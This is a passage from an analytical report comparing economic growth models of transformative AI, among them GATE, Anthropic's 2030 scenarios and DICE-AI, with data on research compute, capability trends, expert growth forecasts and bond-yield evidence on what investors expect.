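Another problem is that GATE uses one elasticity for every pair of tasks. Benzell points out that choosing its value requires knowing how well hedge-clipping substitutes for pouring a latte. Because the few hard-to-replace tasks act as bottlenecks, Benzell advises users to choose a low value. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub objects that the elasticity also stays fixed over time. An AI that begins by helping experienced workers may later supervise or replace them. Golub praises the model's treatment of hardware and software and recommends publication, but suspects that many of its qualitative predictions would change if the elasticity did.

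Another problem is that the planner acts for one average household, which leaves out two influences on saving. If AI takes over most work, income moves from workers to the owners of capital, and future investment depends on how much those owners save. Governments can also change national saving by running deficits. Benzell argues that the planner's main effect is to set the saving rate, and would rather let users choose that rate directly.

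*GATE* concedes many of these points and adds others. The model ignores shortages of training data and does not distinguish physical work from office work, and both omissions probably make its projected growth too fast. It also leaves out AI's effect on research in general, which makes growth too slow. Potlogea and Ho take the criticism from both sides as support for moderate confidence, and argue that nobody should be nearly certain either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't. Their case against extreme certainty is reasonable, but errors in opposite directions cancel only if they are about the same size, and nobody has measured these.

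Golub raises the omission that matters most for safety spending. AI research can cause harm, such as loss of control over weapons or biological hazards, and developers do not bear all of that harm. Golub therefore doubts that society underinvests in AI research and notes that slowing it down may be good for society. Users cannot test this in GATE. They can cap the size of training runs and see how much the cap reduces consumption, but the cap's benefit is always zero because the model contains no danger for it to reduce. In the basic version, any binding limit on AI makes people worse off by construction.

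### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) presents a model that calculates what a user's assumptions about AI development would mean for the US economy up to 2030. The model does not project AI development itself. The Anthropic Institute published it in September 2026, and its authors are Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory. Jones is the economist who calculated the safety budget of 1 percent of GDP.

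The model divides workers into two groups. About 62 percent have cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, and AI directly affects only their tasks. It affects other workers, such as electricians and care workers, indirectly. The user chooses how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, how much it raises productivity, how much of the work it does alone, and how many new tasks it creates for people.

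Korinek and colleagues present three scenarios and attach no probabilities to them. The values below are for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption within those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with the path without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
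| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Unemployment rises because displaced workers need time to find jobs in other occupations. In normal times, an hour spent looking for work in the other occupational group, cognitive or non-cognitive, is 17 percent as effective as an hour spent looking in one's own. Korinek and colleagues lower this to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one. Cognitive wages also fall too slowly to keep everyone employed, so firms lay people off. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by 21.5 percent from its mid-2026 level. Cognitive wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while other workers' wages are 34 percent higher. Total labour income barely changes, and nearly all the extra GDP goes to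 the owners of capital.

Most of the GDP result follows from what the user assumes about capability and adoption. To a first approximation, the productivity gain is a product of four numbers: labour's share of income, the share of tasks AI can affect, adoption, and the gain per task. In the substantial scenario this is

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

where 0.45 is the logarithm of a 57 percent gain. The full model gives 3.1 percent. GDP rises further because the economy also acquires more capital.

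For this report, we changed some inputs in the paper's equations and kept the rest. If displaced workers found jobs at once, the substantial scenario would raise GDP by about 9 percent. Switching only capability and adoption to their values in the extreme scenario would bring the GDP increase to about 25 percent. Switching only the productivity gain, degree of automation and number of new tasks would bring it to just 14 percent.

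Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI and put the median answers into the model. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the website that accompanies the paper, reports the result as a GDP gain of 10 percent by 2030. Respondents said only what they expected AI to do and how much people would use it, and the model converted their answers into GDP. The result is useful for comparing beliefs, but it does not show that the beliefs are right.

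The extreme scenario also depends on a rapid supply of capital. In that scenario, the US capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. The extra capital is worth about $66 trillion, or nearly two years of GDP (calculated for this report). GATE makes such expansion expensive. Korinek and colleagues instead assume that capital increases by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of renting it. They acknowledge that this supplies more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would. They justify the assumption by noting that world markets finance computing equipment and that builders can install it in a year or two.

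The model's projections for research are much more cautious. AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. New ideas do not lead to more automation in the model, so it cannot produce the explosions that Davidson and colleagues found. The user has to include any self-improvement by AI in the assumptions about capability. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, and this is the main reason their projections stop at 2030.

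Eighteen outside economists commented on a draft, among them Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, David Romer and Chris Tonetti. Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions, and it lists criticisms it has not yet addressed. Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others said the modest one understates effects already visible. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI will speed up technological progress. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI's economic effects, so publishing these disagreements is helpful, but it does not replace independent replication.

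Both the paper and the website state that the model leaves out catastrophic risk. The extreme scenario therefore includes no risk of catastrophe, even though Anthropic says such growth would probably require AI that improves itself. A planner can use the model to estimate how large the economy might be, but it gives no basis for choosing what share to spend on AI safety. One percent of US GDP in 2030, for example, would be $341 billion in the modest scenario and $444 billion in the extreme one.

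### AI growth inside a climate model

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, include climate change as a harm that grows with AI. They add AI to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate, and call the result DICE-AI. AI makes the economy more productive and automates tasks, but data centres use a lot of energy and a larger economy emits more. AI also helps cut emissions and adapt to warming. The model's planner chooses how much to invest in AI and, in some versions, how much to spend on reducing emissions.

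The growth rates come from two assumptions about AI's importance. If AI resembles earlier information technology, income per person grows about 2.1 percent a year from mid-century, whereas in DICE without AI, that growth rate falls to 1.8 percent by 2100. If AI resembles the industrial revolution, growth reaches 4.1 percent in 2100. Ye and colleagues treat the 4.1 percent rate as an upper bound and sometimes call it explosive, but it is below the 5.4 percent in Anthropic's "substantial" scenario for 2030.

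With weak climate policy, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 in the slower case and 0.8°C in the faster one. The climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the slower case and a quarter in the faster one. An optimal carbon tax reduces these costs to about 4 percent of the gains in the slower case and about 1 percent in the faster one.

Climate policy also makes AI investment more attractive, although AI increases emissions. In the faster case, the best rate of AI investment in 2100 is 5.1 percent of output with weak policy and 12.7 percent if governments keep warming below 2°C. Limiting warming protects the returns on AI investment by preventing damage to the economy. Spending on AI safety might have a similar effect, but DICE-AI does not test this.

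The growth assumption strongly affects how much climate policy is worth. When AI also helps people adapt, moving from weak to optimal policy saves the equivalent of a permanent 1.3 percent of consumption in the slower case and 22 percent in the faster one. But the assumption changes near-term policy much less. Industrial-revolution-like AI lowers the optimal carbon tax in the early decades and raises it later.

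The DICE-AI result does not carry over directly to extinction risk. Emissions in the model increase with output, so faster growth makes the climate problem larger. But if weak links slow growth, AI's dangers may arrive before the growth does, as Jones pointed out.

### What a safety budget would still need

| | GATE | Anthropic's scenarios | DICE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area and horizon | World, 80 years from 2025 | United States, to 2030 | World, results to 2100 |
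| Main assumptions | Compute needed for automation, returns to research, substitution between tasks | Capability, adoption, productivity gains, difficulty of changing occupation | AI's importance for growth, its energy use, climate damage |
| What the model derives | Investment, timing of automation, growth | GDP, wages, unemployment, labour's share | Emissions, warming, AI investment, best carbon tax |
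| AI catastrophe | No | No | No, only climate damage |
| AI safety spending | No | No | No, only spending on emissions |

To set a safety budget, a modeller would have to add one equation for the danger from AI and another for how safety spending affects it. The danger could depend on any of several quantities that GATE already tracks, including the size of training runs, the number of digital workers and the share of tasks AI can do. If it depended on the largest training run, it would start to rise years before output did, because the planner invests heavily before AI can do much useful work. If it depended instead on the number of digital workers, more of it would arrive along with the growth.

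The equation for safety spending is harder to calibrate. GATE's research equations describe how money improves chips and algorithms, and Epoch AI could set their parameters from decades of prices and benchmark results. As Gan noted, nobody has made comparable measurements for safety research.

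## Measurement: how the assumptions compare with data

More can be measured on the growth side of the argument than on the safety side. Records of AI laboratories' wages, staff and chips go back a decade. OpenAI and Anthropic recently published how well their models predict text. GATE's projected path starts in 2025, so almost two years of it have already passed.

### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

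AI research needs ideas and experiments, and the experiments run on chips. If AI gave a laboratory ten times as many researchers but no more chips, the effect on progress would depend on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labour and research computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Some of these firms are young, so the data include only 27 yearly observations.

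The method relies on prices. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and a laboratory that wants to keep costs down should respond by using more compute per employee. The more easily compute replaces people, the stronger the response. The first version of the estimate is

ln(research compute ÷ employees) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute).

It gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. A σ above 1 means plentiful researchers can largely make up for scarce chips.

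The second version counts experiments instead of calculations. If the next model takes ten times as much compute to train, a full-scale test of a new idea also takes ten times as much. Whitfill and Wu therefore divide research compute by the compute used for training, which adds training compute to the equation as a control. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

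Laboratories used much more compute per employee as compute got cheaper. In the first version, the lower price explains this increase, while in the second the main explanation is the growing size of models, which made full-scale experiments more expensive even though each calculation became cheaper. If compute and researchers have equal weight, ten times as many researchers would raise research effort 4.6-fold under the first estimate and not at all if σ is zero (calculated for this report).

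Twenty-seven observations are too few to show which version is correct, because compute got cheaper at the same time as models got larger. Separating the two effects would require data from a laboratory whose compute got cheaper while its models stayed the same size, which rarely happens at frontier laboratories. Whitfill and Wu see a point in favour of each version. The first uses better data, but adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if the first version were correct.

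The data on research compute are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm in every year. This assumption holds the number of full-scale experiments constant, although that number is the central variable in the second version. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the very close fit is partly automatic. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it did.

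Whitfill and Wu report similar results from their robustness checks, with one exception they do not discuss. The first version's σ falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices another way. In their theory, any value below 1 makes an explosion from software alone implausible. But a σ of 0.89 would barely constrain research for years. With equal weights, ten times as many researchers would raise research effort 2.9-fold, and the eventual ceiling would be about 325 times the starting level (calculated for this report).

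Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They propose that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and compute, then compare the results. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Newer evidence comes from inside Anthropic. In July, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) guessed that researchers there would need to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of research as a whole, because research also needs compute. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and it found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as the blogger Zvi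 Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outsiders cannot check the finding that bears most directly on σ.

METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50 percent, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute. He uses an equation in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by 46 percent. The equation also reproduces METR's July guess, since 3.5^0.55 is 2.0. However, an equation of this form sets σ to exactly 1, and Whitfill and Wu could not determine σ. Tadepalli maintains that the main result does not depend on the specific equation.

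### Does capability follow computing power?

GATE assumes that AI automates more tasks as effective compute grows, whether through more calculations or better algorithms. This is hard to test because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers usually infer it from the improvement in capability that more calculations don't explain. Any surprise in capability is then treated as a change in efficiency, so it can't count against the assumption. Data can still show whether efficiency grows at a steady rate and whether the gains help small and large models equally.

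Estimates vary widely of how fast the compute needed to reach a given AI capability is falling. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Estimates that cover all stages of training range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many benchmarks on one scale without assuming how capability depends on compute, and estimated about sixfold a year.

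In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the disclosure in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes the later stages of training. Another commenter there noted that the newest and largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" models. Even so, some of the models trained with fewer than 10^26 calculations advanced the frontier, and they used at most about twice GATE's figure for the largest training run in early 2025.

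This affects GATE's timing, because the model needs roughly a 230-fold rise in effective compute from early 2025 before AI starts to automate more tasks. If the largest runs had only doubled in size, two years of algorithmic progress would bring the total rise to 18-fold at threefold a year, or 200-fold at tenfold a year (calculated for this report). On the slower estimate, the model's takeoff is still about two years away, while on the faster one it is about to begin. Other laboratories may have trained larger models than Anthropic's, which would bring either date forward.

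It also matters for adding danger to such a model. If an equation tied danger to the size of the largest training run, most of the 2026 Claude models would have changed its result little. According to IT之家's article *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks that compute follows the frontier less closely than people expected, and that a legal threshold of 10^26 calculations could miss capable models.

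OpenAI's data also show unsteady progress. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training, and the loss measures how badly a model then predicts the next piece of text, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. The abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity that OpenAI calls transformative appeared below 0.8.

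*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, the decline should have slowed, because each further tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less.

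The sevenfold ratio probably overstates how much the underlying pace of research has changed. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, because OpenAI made most of its gains in that period at later stages of training. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into pieces, which may have hidden some of the early progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. The figures are therefore weak evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development on a large scale.

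Broader measures of capability accelerated at a different time. Epoch AI estimates that its capabilities index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, when pretraining loss was almost flat. Reasoning models arrived at roughly the same time. Laboratories train these models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success, and this can raise capability without changing the loss. In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the index. GPT-4.5 has a better loss, 0.876, but scores only 137.

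A model that derives capability from compute and steady algorithmic progress would not have predicted either bend. Its user could fit both afterwards by adjusting the rate of algorithmic progress, but that would only describe the past, not test the model.

Algorithmic improvements may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), as described by Cunningham and colleagues, found that pretraining algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. If new algorithms work well only on ever larger runs, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop making progress, however capable they were. Another possible explanation, which doesn't imply such a limit, is that laboratories were expanding their compute throughout this period and had little reason to look for algorithms suited to a fixed amount.

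### GATE's first two years

Actual investment in AI has stayed far below the $25 trillion that GATE's planner spends in 2025. The Irish Times reported in late 2026 that AI investment at the current rate would add up to a quarter of US GDP over five or six years. That is $1.3 to $1.6 trillion a year, or 5 to 6 percent of what the planner spends (calculated for this report). Even with GATE's option for uncertain investors, the planner spends about ten times as much as real investors do.

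Growth is a weaker test so far, because it does not surge to 23 percent until 2027 in GATE's default run. World output grew by a little over 3 percent in 2025, close to its usual rate. The 2027 date depends on the earlier spending, which did not happen, so a surge that year would need a different cause from the one GATE describes.

GATE's investment path does not match actual spending, but the rest of the model could still be right. Real investors may spend less because they lack the planner's perfect foresight, because they cannot buy chips and power quickly enough, or because AI will be worth less than GATE assumes. Total spending is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

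GATE's assumption about chip supply may be too pessimistic. In the model, doubling the world's stock of chips in a year raises the price per chip to about ten times its normal level. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that global AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. The comparison is rough, since part of that growth comes from better chips rather than more chips, and The Irish Times reports steep inflation in the cost of data centre equipment. But suppliers have expanded faster than such a steep cost curve would suggest.

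### AI in the output statistics

AI can raise GDP in two ways that are easy to confuse. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the finished building is useful. AI can also make the rest of the economy more productive, which is the effect that growth models are meant to project.

Most of AI's visible effect on the economy so far comes from construction. The Irish Times reports that AI investment is driving US growth, although much of the money buys imported chips and electrical equipment, which do not count towards US GDP. Labour productivity is also rising, but not nearly enough to pay for the investment. Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research, which the newspaper cites, expects data centre investment to add 1.2 percent to US GDP in 2028.

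In a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues of more than 5,000 executives, described by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, which implies slightly fewer workers. These expectations are close to Anthropic's modest scenario, in which AI raises GDP by 1.6 percent by 2030. GDP leaves out part of AI's benefit, however. Research reviewed by Cunningham and colleagues found that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than AI companies earn from them.

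Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) noted that models had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic job tasks, but that the economic effects of AI "remain muted". Its author then gave AI agents three tasks from his own work, one of which was to rebuild the GATE website. The agent produced a working site, but its growth projections differed vastly from the real model's.

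Models have improved much since then, but they still do worse at real work than on tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than those trends predicted. If this is typical, growth models that take their automation rates from benchmarks will project gains too early.

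### Why the same data fit very different futures

A few more years of data will test the early parts of these models. Anthropic's three scenarios assume that people will use AI for 20, 40 or 60 percent of the tasks it can affect by 2030, and surveys should distinguish between them well before then. Investment, revenue and the falling cost of a given level of capability can also be measured. According to the Irish Times, AI companies will need annual revenue equal to 6 percent of US GDP by 2032 to cover their costs and earn a return. Customers would be unlikely to pay that much for tools that raised output by only 1.6 percent, as in the modest scenario, so today's investment pays off only if AI's effect is larger or foreign sales are very large.

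The later parts of the models are much harder to test, for a mathematical reason. The table, calculated for this report, uses the earlier example in which output needs a machine task and a human task in equal measure. It shows how much output rises when machines get slightly better and when they get 100 times better.

| σ | Machines 10 percent better | Machines 100 times better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +4.8% | 2-fold |
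| 1 | +4.9% | 10-fold |
| 2 | +4.9% | 30-fold |

For a small improvement, the gain depends almost entirely on the machine task's share of costs, which is a half in every row. The value of σ matters only once machines far outperform people. National accounts are not precise enough to show a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, so an economist who fitted all three versions to the early data would have no reason to prefer one.

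Acceleration is also hard to see at first. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth every year in one model, while in another its contribution starts at 0.1 points and doubles each year. After three years, AI has raised output by 0.3 percent in the first model and 0.7 percent in the second. An ordinary change in interest rates or oil prices could hide that difference. After ten years, AI has raised output by 1 percent in the first model and more than doubled it in the second (calculated for this report).

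Present data cannot show how an economy would behave once machines do everything. The closest thing to an early test is AI research, where automation is furthest advanced. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability, but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify, which make up much of the economy.

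## Forecasts and prices: what experts and investors expect

Because current data fit very different futures, some economists study expectations instead. They ask experts how much growth they expect, or try to infer investors' beliefs from bond and share prices. The experts expect growth to accelerate only modestly, even if AI becomes better than people at most tasks. Prices are harder to interpret because very different beliefs can produce the same price.

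### What economists expect if AI advances fast

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete. Only about one in forty of the experts invited are in the sample.

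Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. AI counted as able to do something only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people can.

- In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate one, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive.
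- In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. The survey closed before much of the acceleration described earlier, so those probabilities may be out of date. The growth forecasts for the rapid scenario should be less out of date, because respondents made them assuming that scenario would happen.

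The table gives each group's median forecast of yearly US GDP growth. The last column shows the medians of respondents' own 10th and 90th percentiles.

| | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI | Range for 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
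| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The forecasts for 2025–2029 provide little evidence about the growth models, because AI reaches the level described only at the end of 2030. The later forecasts are more informative. The median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent even after AI has been able to outperform people at most tasks for about fifteen years. No group's median is close to 30 percent. In Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry scenario, by comparison, growth nears 10 percent by 2040.

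Economists most often explained their low forecasts by noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. These are reasonable objections to models like GATE, which assumes that displaced workers move to new tasks instantly. But the survey's website displayed past growth prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pulled the forecasts towards past rates. The superforecasters also earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions rather than on forecasts of growth twenty years ahead.

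The forecasts also vary widely around the medians. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts of annual growth for 2025–2029, the middle 80 percent of the distribution ran from 0.7 to 4.6 percent overall and from 1.2 to 6.4 percent with rapid progress. For 2045–2049, the AI specialists' pooled forecast gives about a one in ten chance of growth above 10 percent a year if progress is rapid.

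None of this is an estimate of extinction risk. The questions were about GDP, though some economists mentioned existential risk as a possible drag on growth in the rapid scenario. Someone who thought AI had a 5 percent chance of killing everyone by 2050 could give nearly the same median growth forecast as someone who thought the chance was zero.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

Growth forecasts can differ because people disagree about what AI will be able to do or about how AI with given capabilities would affect the economy. Only the second disagreement is about the growth models. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the main disagreement was about AI's capabilities.

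Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They attribute about four fifths of the variance in economists' forecasts to each forecaster's own uncertainty. For growth to 2030, 98 percent of the variance due to disagreement between forecasters concerns growth within a given scenario, and only 2 percent concerns how likely the scenarios are (calculated for this report from their results).

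That result depends on the economists' shared belief that AI's effect will be modest. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability below 7 percent, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, a 13-point difference in that probability changes the overall growth forecast by only about 0.1 points. If rapid progress added 20 points, the same difference would change the forecast by more than 2.5 points (also calculated here). Disagreement about capability therefore matters more when people expect AI to have a larger effect on growth.

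The scenarios were also broad. "Rapid" has no upper limit, so one respondent may have imagined AI that barely qualifies while another imagined something far more capable. The calculation counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because respondents' written explanations suggest they understood the scenarios similarly.

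In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults about AI and used its own scenario model to work out what their answers implied for the economy. The typical answers imply the 10 percent GDP gain by 2030 mentioned earlier and unemployment of around 5 percent. About one in ten respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario.

If the 10 percent gain builds up from mid-2026, it adds nearly 3 percentage points a year to growth (calculated for this report). Yet when Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly about GDP growth, the median answer for total growth was 2.4 percent. The surveys took place at least six months apart and had different respondents, so differing opinions about AI may explain part of the gap. But people may also hold fairly bold views about AI without working out the GDP growth those views would imply in an economic model.

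### The interest-rate test

Investors have money at stake, and those who buy thirty-year bonds have a reason to think about the distant future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should therefore show whether markets expect transformative AI.

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. In both cases, borrowers must offer higher interest to attract savings. The simplest version of the theory gives

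real interest rate = ρ + δ + γ × g,

where ρ is pure time preference, δ is the yearly probability of extinction, γ is the curvature of utility and g is the growth of consumption. With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 1, growth of 2 percent and no extinction risk, the rate is 3 percent. If growth rises to 30 percent, the rate rises to 31 percent. If growth stays at 2 percent but the risk of extinction is 10 percent a year, the rate is 13 percent.

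Earlier research often found little connection between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of measuring expected inflation. They use inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and surveys of long-term inflation expectations in 89 countries. In their data, higher real rates go with higher growth over the following 10 to 20 years. But inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades, so they cover few separate 20-year periods, none of which includes anything like explosive growth.

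Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted in *AGI and the EMH* (January 2023) that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They thought markets were either right that transformative AI was unlikely within that time or badly underestimating it. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet visible in interest rates.

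Low rates are good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth or extinction, but they give little evidence about whether investors assign smaller probabilities to either. The yields below are this report's calculations for a 30-year inflation-linked bond, using the same values of ρ and γ as above and assuming ordinary growth of 2 percent.

| What investors believe | Real yield |
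|---|---|
| AI changes nothing | 3.00% |
| 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth from year 15 onwards | 3.35% |
| 10 percent chance of extinction before the bond pays out | 3.35% |
| 1 percent chance of extinction before the bond pays out | 3.03% |

A 10 percent chance of extraordinary wealth and a 10 percent chance of extinction have the same effect on the yield, because in both cases the bond's payout is worth almost nothing to its owner. A 1 percent chance of extinction, the one-time risk in Jones's spending paper, raises the yield by 0.03 percentage points. Ordinary economic news can move yields by more than that, so bond yields might not reveal a risk large enough to justify heavy safety spending.

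The test also cannot separate doubts about AI's capabilities from doubts about its economic effects. Investors who expect very capable AI but agree with Karger's economists about growth would demand only about one extra percentage point of interest.

### Bond yields around AI releases

Many things affect the level of interest rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) look instead at how rates change when news about AI arrives. In the first version, circulated in July 2025 as *Pricing Transformative AI*, they found that yields on US government bonds fell around the release of major AI models. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so MIT Sloan was wrong to say in its summary of the research that bond prices fell.

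The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Around these dates, average yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Outside experts often get early access to models, so some of the news may have leaked.

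Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain the pattern by measuring how yields moved around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of each date, falls as large as those around the real releases were rare, even after a correction for testing many kinds of bond at once (p = 0.039). The result is weaker for a window of 30 days (p = 0.13) and in a second test that makes different assumptions about release dates and bond yields.

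Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group. They did not rise around the second, perhaps because even those releases made human-level AI by 2040 look slightly more likely on average.

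In the simple theory, a fall in yields means that investors expect slower growth or a lower probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an economy so rich that money no longer matters. With γ at 2, the average release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second number is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by γ. The data fit either change or a mixture of both.

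The growth reading implies that, across all 30 releases, investors cut their forecast of annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which would leave little of the usual 2 percent. Andrews and Farboodi consider changes of this size surprisingly large and look for other explanations.

The relative prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds with the same payout date changed at longer maturities, so the probability of an extreme outcome cannot be the only thing that changed. A change in that probability alone would have raised the value of both bonds in the same proportion. The comparison cannot show whether the perceived risk of extinction also changed.

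### Other reasons for yields to fall

Several economists have since proposed ways good news about AI could lower yields even as investors expect faster growth. Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), divides households into those that gain from AI and those that lose. If the gains go mainly to shareholders, the people whose savings set the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer and so want to save more. In Maresca's baseline, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Ricardo Caballero proposes a related explanation in which AI enriches wealthy households, whose high saving rates push interest rates down.

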